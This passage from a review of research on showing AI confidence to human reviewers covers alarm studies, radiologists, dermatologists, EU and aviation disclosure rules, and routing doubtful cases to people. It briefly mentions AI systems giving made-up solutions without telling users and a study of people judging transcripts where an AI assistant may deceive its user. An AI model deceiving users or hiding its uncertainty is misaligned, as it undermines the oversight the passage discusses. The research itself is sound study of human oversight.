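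Wiczorek and colleagues compared alarms with two, three and four levels, counting the green light for "normal" as a level. Their 44 participants, all master's students, ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automatic system checked containers for faults. For each alert, a student had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, using only the alarm's message. The students were also doing an arithmetic task. In every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and all three systems gave 68 alerts and had a d′ of 1.7. After a practice round, the researchers told the students how often each kind of alert was true.

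| Alarm system | Alert | Number of alerts | Share that were true | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The students made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels and the most with two. The number of alerts they acted on did not differ significantly between the systems, but the graded alarms helped them choose better which alerts to act on. They made significantly fewer unnecessary repairs with the graded alarms. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly, and Wiczorek and colleagues stress that misses matter more for safety.

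The table allows a rough estimate of both kinds of error, because the students could not see the containers and so could not tell a true alert from a false one of the same colour. They would have made about 22 unnecessary repairs with two levels, 10 with three and 9 with four. They would have missed about 14, 12 and 10 of the 30 faulty containers, so even with four levels they would have missed about a third of the faults. The graded alarms may therefore have reduced misses too, but groups of about 15 students were too small to confirm a difference of this size.

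The scoring partly explains why the students let so many faults pass. A missed fault cost them two points, and so did an unnecessary repair. If a miss costs *m* times as much as a false alarm, and acting on an alert takes no time, then acting pays when the probability that the alert is true exceeds

1/(1 + m).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, responding to an alert is worthwhile only when the chance that it is correct is above 50%. A student who wanted the most points from the alert task should therefore have ignored every alert from the two-level system and every yellow alert from the others. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to about 9%. It would then be worth responding even to the four-level system's yellow alerts, and the best strategy would lead to the same 68 repairs with all three systems.

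Extra levels therefore change what a sensible person does only if they separate cases worth acting on from cases that are not. This limits how far the result applies to reviewing AI output, where a missed error often does much more harm than a needless check. A graded signal could still help a reviewer decide what to check first and for how long, as Lijo's formula implies. The experiment could not show that benefit because participants could only choose whether to press a repair button.

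Graded alarms can also lead people to ignore more alerts in total. Wiczorek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same simulation, in which students responded to about 70% of the alerts from a binary alarm. With a three-level alarm, they responded to 99% of the red alerts but only 31% of the yellow warnings, which came to 47% of all alerts. Most of the yellow warnings were false, so ignoring one was usually correct, but a student who ignored them would also miss real faults that the system had rated as unlikely.

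### More levels or a better threshold

The four-level alarm's success may have a simpler explanation. The students acted on all the red alerts, most of the amber ones and almost none of the yellow ones. As Wiczorek and colleagues point out, the students may have been treating it as a binary alarm with a higher threshold, set between yellow and amber.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, tested this by adding a binary alarm with a high threshold to the comparison. Only the four-level alarm and the high-threshold binary alarm improved the sensitivity of the person and alarm working together, compared with a low-threshold binary alarm. The high-threshold binary alarm also led to the fewest misses, even though on its own it misses more than the other systems do.

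The chemical plant experiment shows how this can happen. If the four-level system's yellow alerts were turned green, 34 alerts would remain, about 68% of them true, and about 7 of the 30 faulty containers would get no alert. People who acted on every remaining alert would miss only those 7. The students using the low-threshold alarm missed about 14 faulty containers, even though it failed to flag only about one, because they ignored nearly half of its alerts.

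This weakens the case for fine-grained displays more than the case for showing uncertainty at all. A binary alarm is still an uncertainty signal if it separates likely errors from unlikely ones. But the designer has to choose the threshold in advance, and the right choice depends on how much harm a missed error would do and how much time the reviewer has. A hospital and an advertising agency might want very different thresholds for the same language model. Showing several confidence levels, or the confidence score itself, lets each reviewer set their own threshold.

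Reviewers of AI output can also usually check the output itself. In two studies reported in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey gave people access to information that showed whether an alert was valid. When the researchers raised the cost of that information, likelihood alarms had no advantage over binary ones. This is discouraging for the view, because good advice about where to look should be more useful when checking costs more. Extra alert levels also don't always help in real tasks with richer information. Adding a third level to a cockpit traffic alert, for example, brought no benefit.

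### Graded advice in baggage screening

Baggage screening is closer to ordinary review, because the screener sees the image as well as the aid's advice. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) simulated a subway checkpoint with 18 graduate students. They had nine seconds per image to decide whether a bag contained a forbidden item, such as a knife or a gun, and 30% of the bags did. The aid drew a red rectangle around each item it detected.

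With the binary alarm, the aid labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe". The likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for the aid's less confident judgements. Every student used both alarms. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with six students at each level, and the students knew how accurate their aid was.

At 70% and 80% reliability, the students' sensitivity did not differ significantly between the alarms. At 90%, it was clearly worse with the likelihood alarm, with an average d′ of 1.87, below the 2.56 that the aid would have achieved alone. With the binary alarm, their sensitivity was about 11% higher than the aid's alone. At these sensitivities, a screener with a neutral criterion would miss about 17% of forbidden items with the likelihood alarm and about 8% with the binary alarm.

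The likelihood alarm gave students at least as much information as the binary alarm, since they could read "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". The extra labels must therefore have changed how some students searched or decided. The inconsistent meaning of "Danger" may have contributed. Zhou treats the label as conveying the same information in both alarms, but at 90% reliability it was right about 79% of the time in the binary alarm and 89% in the likelihood alarm. A student who carried expectations from one alarm to the other would have misjudged how often "Danger" was right.

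Each group had only six students, so one or two unusual performances could have moved its average a long way. This makes both the harm at 90% and the lack of a benefit at 70% and 80% weak evidence, and the harm needs to be replicated before designers act on it. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that graded confidence reliably helps people who can inspect the evidence themselves.

In interviews, the students with the least reliable aid said they wanted more information, even if it slowed them down, and felt they had to check every "Safe" image carefully. They preferred the likelihood alarm. The students with the most reliable aid were willing to follow its advice. These preferences make sense, because when an aid makes fewer errors, there are fewer that a confidence signal could help reviewers catch. But the likelihood alarm did not significantly improve the first group's screening.

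### Probabilities in skin cancer diagnosis

In an early study with modern AI, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) gave clinicians several forms of AI support for diagnosing images of skin lesions. Good AI support made clinicians more accurate than either they or the AI were alone, and the least experienced gained the most. Showing a probability for each possible diagnosis worked better than showing similar images with known diagnoses.

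A list of probabilities gives reviewers both advice and a measure of its uncertainty. A clinician who sees 55% for melanoma and 40% for a harmless mole learns which diagnosis the AI favours and that it is a close call. The improvement could have come mostly from the advice. To isolate the value of showing uncertainty, an experiment would have to give reviewers the same advice with and without it. Tschandl and colleagues also found that faulty AI misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts, so showing probabilities does not protect reviewers if the probabilities are wrong.

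### What European rules ask systems to disclose

The transparency and oversight duties in the EU's AI Act do not require a confidence figure on every output. Under Article 13, a system's instructions for use must state the accuracy that its provider has tested and that users can expect. They must also include, where applicable, information that helps users interpret its output. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias.

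A provider could meet the accuracy requirement by giving an overall accuracy figure for the system. McGuirl and Sarter gave that kind of information to the group of pilots who did worse. The duty to help people interpret outputs might lead some providers to show confidence case by case, but neither article names that method.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning these general duties into technical requirements for aviation. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. A second proposal is meant to connect these general specifications to existing aviation rules.

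In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) defines transparency and explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The appropriate level of explanation depends on the safety and operational context. In the same paper, human oversight includes training, alerting and the ability to override the system and recover from problems. EASA warns that people may trust outputs too much or too little and that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

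*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, by the editorial team of the drone website 120mAGL, summarises the proposal's section on human-centred design. It says systems must provide "operational explainability" and support shared situational awareness between the person and the AI. It describes explainability as a system's ability to tell an operator why it made a recommendation, which is different from telling the operator how likely the recommendation is to be wrong. An air traffic controller might receive a clear reason for a route change and still not know that the system was only 60% confident in its recommendation.

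In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposal, EASA lists "uncertainty in outcomes" among the challenges it addresses, along with how systems behave on data outside the conditions they were designed for. It says operators need to understand a system's limitations so that they can intervene safely. Those aims are compatible with showing confidence on each case, but an operator can know a system's general limitations without knowing whether one affects the current output.

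Pilots' organisations have asked for something closer to case-by-case disclosure. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (De Vos, 2026) reports on a joint position paper in which the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations ask for AI systems that offer pilots options instead of directives, echoing the icing researchers' concern about command displays. They also say that pilots must be able to understand how reliable those options are and under what conditions they may fail. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale it was worried about systems that reach the limits of their design and produce made-up solutions "without disclosing this to the end user".

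## The view that reviewers ignore or misread confidence

An uncertainty signal helps only as far as the reviewer acts on it. In the earlier example, a reviewer with time to check 200 of 1,000 outputs found 60 errors by following 200 useful flags. If this reviewer instead used the flags to choose only 20 of the outputs and picked the other 180 at random, they would find about 23 errors. With no flags at all, they would find 20. Removing the flags would therefore make this reviewer miss about 3 more errors, compared with 40 more for a reviewer who always followed them.

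Some people think most reviewers tend to ignore or misread the confidence that AI systems display. Several experiments support them, including a large one in which professional radiologists did worse on some cases after seeing an AI system's probabilities. If they are right, reviewers lose little that they were using when a system stops showing its uncertainty.

### Three alert levels in the cockpit

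In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe expected a graded alert to help pilots divide their attention, because a pilot could turn to a serious alert at once and let a doubtful one wait. They ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, who used a joystick to hold a drifting cursor on target while watching a small map of nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would pass within three miles. A two-level alert either announced a conflict or stayed silent. A three-level alert added an intermediate warning, spoken or amber, for aircraft that would pass close to the three-mile limit.

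The third level did not make pilots more accurate overall in either experiment. In the first, their tracking error was about 7% higher with three levels than with two. In the second, when the tracking task was difficult, they were worse at telling conflicts from safe passes with three levels than with two.

The counts of alerts in each experiment suggest why. This table gives the share of aircraft in each category that were real conflicts.

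| Alert | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels: conflict | 78% | 72% |
| Two levels: silence | 29% | 18% |
| Three levels: conflict | 81% | 71% |
| Three levels: intermediate | 48% | 50% |
| Three levels: silence | 28% | 14% |

An extra alert level should make the top alert more trustworthy, as it did in the simulated chemical plant, but it hardly did so in the cockpit task. The pilots gained an intermediate warning that was right about half the time, and silence became only slightly safer to trust. The result is good evidence against adding a level like that one, but weaker evidence against levels that sort cases well. With 12 pilots per experiment, the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

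*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes two other null results. In one, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) had people do three tasks at once while an automatic system corrected abnormal gauge readings, and told them that the system caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of the problems. The study found no sign that this information improved trust or performance, but the comparison group came from an earlier study, and the figures described the system's general record rather than its confidence about a particular reading.

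Fletcher and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing case-by-case confidence. Their participants looked at simulated sonar returns and decided whether a target was present, while rings on the display showed how likely a target was. The rings did not seem to improve participants' ability to tell targets from noise.

### Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, recruited 227 working radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They saw the X-rays alone or with the AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each condition, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers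 compared the answers with the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

Radiologists vary greatly in skill, which makes it hard to compare one group with another. The researchers therefore had 33 of them read the same 60 patient cases in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. Another 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

Seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though its AUROC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of them. The best possible combination of its predictions and theirs would have reached 0.88. The radiologists had studied the AI's record and 50 examples of its output before they started, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, by about 4%.

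The radiologists did use the AI's probabilities, which pulled their estimates closer to the AI's and shrank the average gap by 18%. But the average result combined gains on some cases with losses on others. Seeing the AI's probability helped the radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but it made their estimates and treatment decisions worse when the probability fell in the middle of the range. The AI also helped on cases where they would have been unsure by themselves and hurt on cases where they would have confidently ruled the condition out.

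These results count against the view that expressed doubt leads reviewers to check more carefully. A probability near 50% expresses uncertainty, and on those cases the radiologists would have done better, on average, without seeing it.

However, the experiment compared showing radiologists the AI's probability with showing them no AI output. Reviewers whose system suppresses its uncertainty usually still receive an answer, which here would be "present" or "absent", and no radiologist in the experiment saw an answer in that form. It could well have done more harm than the probability in doubtful cases, because a probability near 50% would have looked like a definite finding. The experiment is therefore better evidence that radiologists misuse probabilities than that they would lose nothing by seeing only the AI's verdict.

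### How more information can make a diagnosis worse

Bayes' rule describes how new evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often that evidence turns up when the condition is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Agarwal and colleagues used this to measure how far the radiologists departed from the rule:

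log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading).

A person who follows Bayes' rule and works out the likelihood ratio correctly has b = d = 1. In the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so an AI prediction that should have multiplied the odds of disease by ten multiplied them by only about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*, in contrast to automation bias.

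Besides giving the AI's prediction too little weight, the radiologists treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. This second mistake explains why they sometimes did worse. Someone who only gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, that a radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 50% chance, and that the AI then gives 30%. The AI's figure is well above 10%, so if it were a separate test it would be further evidence of disease. The likelihood ratio would be

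(0.3/0.7) ÷ (0.1/0.9) ≈ 3.9,

and the radiologist's estimate should rise from 50% to about 79%. But perhaps both of them are reacting to the same shadow. If the AI has already taken account of everything the radiologist noticed, the right answer is 30%. With the weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, a radiologist who made this mistake would move to about 59%. Neglecting the AI limits the damage, but the estimate still goes the wrong way.

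To check this explanation, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the real cases by whether it predicted that the AI's probabilities would help or harm. The probabilities reduced the radiologists' average error by 0.095, on a scale from 0 to 1, in cases where it predicted help, and increased the error by 0.042 in cases where it predicted harm. Bayes' rule predicts improvement in both groups, and so does neglect alone. The researchers also considered whether fear of liability made radiologists willing to raise their estimates but never to lower them. That does not fit, because the radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

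People may make the same mistake when they judge answers in words. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI systems. Each team agreed on an answer and then saw the answers of two systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation. Teams and systems did better together than either did alone. But when one system repeated a team's wrong answer, the team passed up a correct suggestion from the other 64.5% of the time. If the system was wrong for the same reason as the players, its agreement should have counted for little.

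Confidence scores helped little there, because when humans and AI disagreed, the scores were little better than chance at identifying the right answer. Explanations that cited particular clues in the question helped more, and teams that saw them were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

### Doctors who keep their first answer

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found even greater neglect among dermatologists. Each of the 223 doctors rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time.

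In 1,384 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. The doctor switched to the right answer in 139 of them, or 10%. Overall, the AI's advice raised the doctors' accuracy by one percentage point, to 65%. They would have been right 79% of the time if they had always followed it.

The doctors' caution also did little to separate good advice from bad. In another 569 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor gave up the right answer in 82 (14%). The scoring may exaggerate this, since a rating near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, which made a right answer easier to lose than to gain. Doctors who trusted the AI more accepted more of its advice, both correct and incorrect. Encouraging trust would therefore probably change how readily doctors accept advice more than how well they judge it.

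The study provides less evidence about displayed confidence. The AI's ratings always fell 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, and the researchers chose the exact number at random. A doctor who ignored the difference between a rating of 77 and one of 84 lost nothing, because that difference was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

Ignoring good advice can still do harm. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, 125 people looked for bleeding in brain scans. Their diagnoses suffered more when they ignored correct AI advice than when they followed incorrect advice. They ignored correct advice less often when it came with an explanation.

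How well these results apply to AI oversight depends on whether reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer. The dermatologists and trivia teams had to, which probably made them more attached to their own answers. Someone who reviews a contract summary written by a language model usually starts from the AI's version and may never form a separate one. That reviewer is more at risk of accepting too much of the AI's work than too little.

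In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts images of blood cells with an AI's prediction and an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. But the researchers chose the examples so that half the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, and every expert saw the scores, so the study cannot show whether the scores prevented any mistakes.

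### Whether people turn probabilities into yes or no

Another explanation for disappointing results is that people read a probability as a yes or no, so that 55% and 95% both become "yes". There is less evidence for this than for neglect. The students in the chemical plant experiment may have treated four alarm levels as two, but they could only repair each container or leave it, so their decisions would have been yes or no however well they understood the alarm.

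Spain and Bliss found a more gradual response in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*. They gave 41 students one second to look for a target in a simulated radar image, then showed them an aid's confidence that a target was present, which was 25%, 50% or 75%. These figures matched how often a target was actually present. When the images were clear, the students reported a target 34%, 52% and 77% of the time, respectively. If they had treated the confidence as a yes-or-no answer, they would have reported a target almost never at 25% and almost always at 75%.

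They also raised more false alarms, on 26% of the images without a target when the aid's confidence was 25% and on 63% when it was 75%. Spain and Bliss describe this as a cost of showing confidence, but some increase is optimal under signal detection theory, because a person should need less evidence to report a target when targets are common.

The students might have done better with a cruder reading of the aid's confidence, reporting a target every time it was 75% and never when it was 25%. They would then have made 6 mistakes in every 24 clear images at each level, whereas the averages imply that they made about 7. Like the radiologists, they used the aid's confidence but gave it too little weight compared with their own impressions.

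Using words instead of numbers does not seem to solve the problem. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) received a qualitative recommendation from an AI, with no exact probability. They showed the same automation neglect, putting weight on their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate. However, they appeared to give the AI more weight if they believed it was more accurate.

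### Cases that are hard for the person too

A reviewer may also understand a warning but be unable to use it. In the cockpit experiments, the intermediate alert appeared only when another aircraft would pass three or four miles away. Pilots would find these passes the hardest to judge by eye because the limit was three miles. The alert marked the difficult cases but did not make them easier to judge.

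Under Lijo's formula, a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong deserved about 18 minutes of checking when an error took an average of 5 minutes to find. Suppose instead that errors in doubtful drafts are so well hidden that they take an average of 200 minutes to find. Checking then saves time overall only if the chance of an error is above 200/(600 − 10), or about 34%, so a reviewer who wants to save time should let the 30% draft through unchecked. An observer might conclude that the reviewer had ignored the warning, when the reviewer had read it correctly and decided that checking would probably take more time than it saved.

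A confidence signal can separate right outputs from wrong ones quite well and still add little to a reviewer's performance. Its benefit depends on how often the reviewer can find the errors it flags. If the AI system and the reviewer tend to get the same cases wrong, the signal will mostly flag errors that the reviewer is unlikely to recognise.

Fresh evidence can make such a case easier. The clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy, so an uncertain prediction might help if it prompted a radiologist without the history to ask for it. A pilot can wait until an aircraft is closer and its path is easier to judge. In an example from Wang and colleagues, software estimated how much each piece of information about a patient contributed to the uncertainty of a lung cancer prediction. The largest share came from an entry that recorded only whether the patient smoked. An oncologist who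 saw this said it was necessary to know how much the patient smoked, which someone could find out by asking.

### The reply that the form of the number matters

Defenders of displayed confidence can answer that some of these experiments gave people the wrong number. Du and colleagues distinguish three ways to describe a detector's accuracy. The first is its overall accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right. The second is its predictive values, the probabilities that an alert is correct and that a silence is correct. The third is its *hit rate*, the share of real threats that set it off, together with its *correct-rejection rate*, the share of harmless cases in which it stays silent.

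People easily confuse the hit rate with the predictive value of an alert. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner with a hit rate and a correct-rejection rate of 95%, used where 1% of bags contain a threat. Out of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat, and the scanner raises an alarm for 95 of them. It also raises a false alarm for 5% of the 9,900 harmless bags, which is 495. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

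95/(95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step. The odds of a threat before the alarm are 1 to 99. An alarm is 19 times as likely for a dangerous bag as for a harmless one (95% against 5%), so the odds after the alarm are 19 to 99. An officer who takes "95% accurate" to mean that 95% of alarms are real will overestimate the chance of a threat by a factor of about six.

Du and colleagues infer from this that the officer needs to search only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. This is a mistake, because the officer does not know which 16 contain threats. If missing a threat is more than about five times as bad as a needless search, as it surely is at an airport, the officer should search all 100.

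The same arithmetic applies to software that flags errors in AI output. If the software flags 95% of wrong outputs and passes 95% of correct ones, 89% of its flags will be right when 30% of the outputs are wrong, 68% when 10% are wrong and 16% when 1% are wrong. So when a developer improves the underlying model and errors become rarer, the flags are right less often, even if the flagging software works as before. An AUROC does not reveal this, since it depends on hit and false-alarm rates and not on how common errors are. A reviewer needs to know how often a flag is right on the current system's output.

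Du and colleagues tested whether the choice of number affects behaviour by giving 60 university students a simulated drone task. The students used a joystick to keep the drones steady and searched photographs from the drones for a person, but they could see the display for only one of these tasks at a time. An automatic detector called out "Danger" when it found a threat, and threats were present in 30% of trials. Each student used two detectors, one that was right 74% of the time and one that was right 90% of the time. One group saw each detector's predictive values, another its overall accuracy, and the third its hit and correct-rejection rates.

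The table shows how often each group relied on the detector's silence, meaning they neither checked the photographs nor reported a threat. It also shows each group's average score per trial, out of 15, for the two tasks combined.

| Information shown | Relied on silence, weaker detector | Relied on silence, stronger detector | Score, weaker detector | Score, stronger detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
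| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

When the weaker detector stayed silent, it was right 92% of the time, but only the group who saw that figure usually trusted its silence. The group who saw hit and correct-rejection rates kept returning to photographs that rarely contained anything, and scored significantly lower overall than the other two groups. They did not know how common threats were, so they could only have guessed at the predictive values. Du and colleagues suggest that people might make better use of such rates if they also knew how common threats were, or if the figures were given as counts, such as 95 out of 590.

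This experiment only partly supports the reply. The form of the number had no significant effect on how accurately or quickly the students found threats, or on how often they followed an alert without checking it. The gain came from the joystick task, because students who trusted the silences had more time for it. This is a benefit, since a reviewer who can safely skip some outputs has more time for others. But the students who saw predictive values did not use the time they saved to find more threats. Students who saw overall accuracy, which was the same for every alert and silence, also had total scores about as high as those who saw predictive values.

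The reply also works better for some of the null results than for others. Bagheri and Jamieson disclosed something close to a hit rate, the kind of figure Du and colleagues found least useful. But the sonar operators and the radiologists saw the probability that a target or a disease was present, which is the kind Du and colleagues recommend. A percentage cannot show how far the AI's figure rested on features of the X-ray that the radiologists had already taken into account, which they would also have needed to know.

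## The view that doubtful cases should go to people instead

People who favour deferral would use the AI's confidence figure to decide whether a case goes to a person at all. The reviewer would not see the figure, so they could not misread it, and would judge the case as usual. With deferral, the radiologists who gave the AI's probabilities too little weight would not have had to weigh them, because they would have read only the X-rays that the AI was unsure about and left the others to it.

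### How deferral works

In the simplest version, which researchers call *selective prediction*, the system gives every case a confidence score, decides those above a fixed threshold, and leaves the rest to a person. In *learning to defer*, the system also estimates whether a person would do better, since passing on a case doesn't help if the person is even more likely to get it wrong. CoDoC, a medical system that Dvijotham and colleagues described in 2023, took this second approach. It learned when to rely on a diagnostic AI and when to defer to a clinician by comparing the AI's past scores and clinicians' past opinions with the confirmed diagnoses.

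In the earlier example, if the 200 flagged outputs go to a person and the other 800 take effect without review, no one catches the 40 errors among those 800. The final error rate can't be lower than the share of all cases that are both wrong and above the threshold, which is 4% here, however well people review the rest. The designer can lower this minimum only by finding a better score or by sending people more cases.

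A reviewer who only used the flags as a guide could still open an unflagged output that looked odd. Deferral removes that chance.

### Mammograms that only the AI reads

In Dutch breast cancer screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study of what would have happened if an AI had read some of them alone. Sarah Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 past exams from 15,522 women, setting thresholds on one half and testing them on the other.

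The AI gave each exam a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of how uncertain that probability was. Verboom says the second number is necessary because deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the probability alone is not always a good guide to certainty. If the AI was confident that the probability was low, the exam counted as normal. If it was confident that the probability was high, the woman was to be called back for more tests. Two radiologists read the remaining exams.

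The AI would have read 38% of the exams alone. Per 1,000 exams, the combined method found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women, compared with 6.7 cancers and 23.9 recalls when radiologists read every exam. The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the rest, so the uncertainty estimate picked out exams on which the AI was worse at recognising cancer.

Three cases show what the method can catch and miss. Two women had invasive cancers that the AI would have called normal, but it was uncertain about both, so their exams would have gone to radiologists. The third had an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The AI was confident that her exam was normal, so no radiologist would have seen it. Hers was the only cancer detected at screening that the AI would have missed in this way. One radiologist had seen nothing suspicious on the exam, the other had, and a further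 review led to the recall.

The study reused readings that radiologists had made while reading every exam, so it could not show how well they would read if they saw only doubtful ones. Reading 38% fewer exams also might not save 38% of their time, because doubtful exams may take longer. Verboom wants further research, ideally a prospective trial, to measure the time saved. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the figures probably would not apply exactly to other countries. In the United States, for example, usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

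Some prospective evidence supports a related method. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports on a study in which radiologists read only about a third of exams, because the AI had classified the others as low risk. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the recall rate by nearly as much. But the system selected exams by their risk, not by its own uncertainty, so the study supports letting AI handle some exams alone more than it supports using the AI's doubt to choose which ones.

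### Sending doubtful facts to human raters

Deferral improves on the AI alone only if people do better than the AI on the cases they receive. If a share *d* of all cases goes to people, who get a share *h* of them right where the AI would have got a share *a* right, overall accuracy changes by

d × (h − a).

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured all three quantities in a fact-checking task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence's accuracy up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed with the most common one. Online participants judged the same sentences without AI help. Each sentence received an average of 5.5 usable ratings, and the study used the majority verdict.

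The table shows how the two compared when the threshold was 0.62. The middle row follows from the other two.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Both did worse on the doubtful sentences, but the AI's accuracy fell much further. Sending those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, which matches the formula:

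(280/1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

The AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were above the threshold, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold from among those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be slightly smaller.

They then tested nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. Individual raters got 69.3% right without help and 73.3% when they saw the AI's search results and the evidence it had selected. No other form of help made a significant difference. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, whether or not they also saw its confidence. These results support using the AI's confidence to choose which cases go to people, then hiding it from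 the people who judge them.

When raters saw the search results and evidence, and their answers were combined by majority vote, people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy. Practice may account for part of that gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, combined accuracy was 90.3% when more practised raters worked without help. Evidence no longer gave these raters a significant benefit, and they were less accurate when they saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together than when they had no help.

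### When the AI's doubt does not find the right cases

Deferring to people helped much less in a follow-up that covered more kinds of work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini and online participants answer questions about science, logic, long texts and facts they could look up, and judge transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. On 952 test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between them was right 69.3% of the time, or on about four more items than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

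People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing could not have raised accuracy much above 78%. The AI's confidence also predicted those items poorly. On the deception transcripts, its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance.

The results were better on the questions most like the earlier fact-checking task. On factual questions that required a search, deferral raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. That is about the same gain as Jain and colleagues found, although here it came from just three of 180 questions.

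Xu and colleagues also examined 122 of the items on which the AI had the least confidence. The AI got 76 of them wrong, but individual participants without help did worse. They were right on 28.4% of the items, compared with 37.7% for the AI. Sending each of these items to one person would have lowered accuracy, even though the AI's low confidence seems like a good reason to ask a person.

Showing participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came on items the AI got right. On the 76 items it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

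The participants were not specialists, and some questions required graduate-level chemistry or physics. Deferring those questions to experts might have been worthwhile. The study does show that an AI's low confidence does not by itself mean that the person who gets the question next will do better.

### Withholding advice

In another design, a person makes every decision and the system offers advice only when it is confident. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Just how sure are you?* with two small models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. They first trained the models to state their confidence more accurately, partly by showing them questions with the image blacked out so that the models learned to be less confident without visual evidence.

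They then withheld any answer with a confidence below 6 on a 10-point scale. On questions like those in its training data, one of the models, MedGemma, gave advice in about 74 of every 100 cases and was wrong in only 3. On the hardest set of questions, the original model gave 76 wrong recommendations per 100 cases, and the trained model gave 25.

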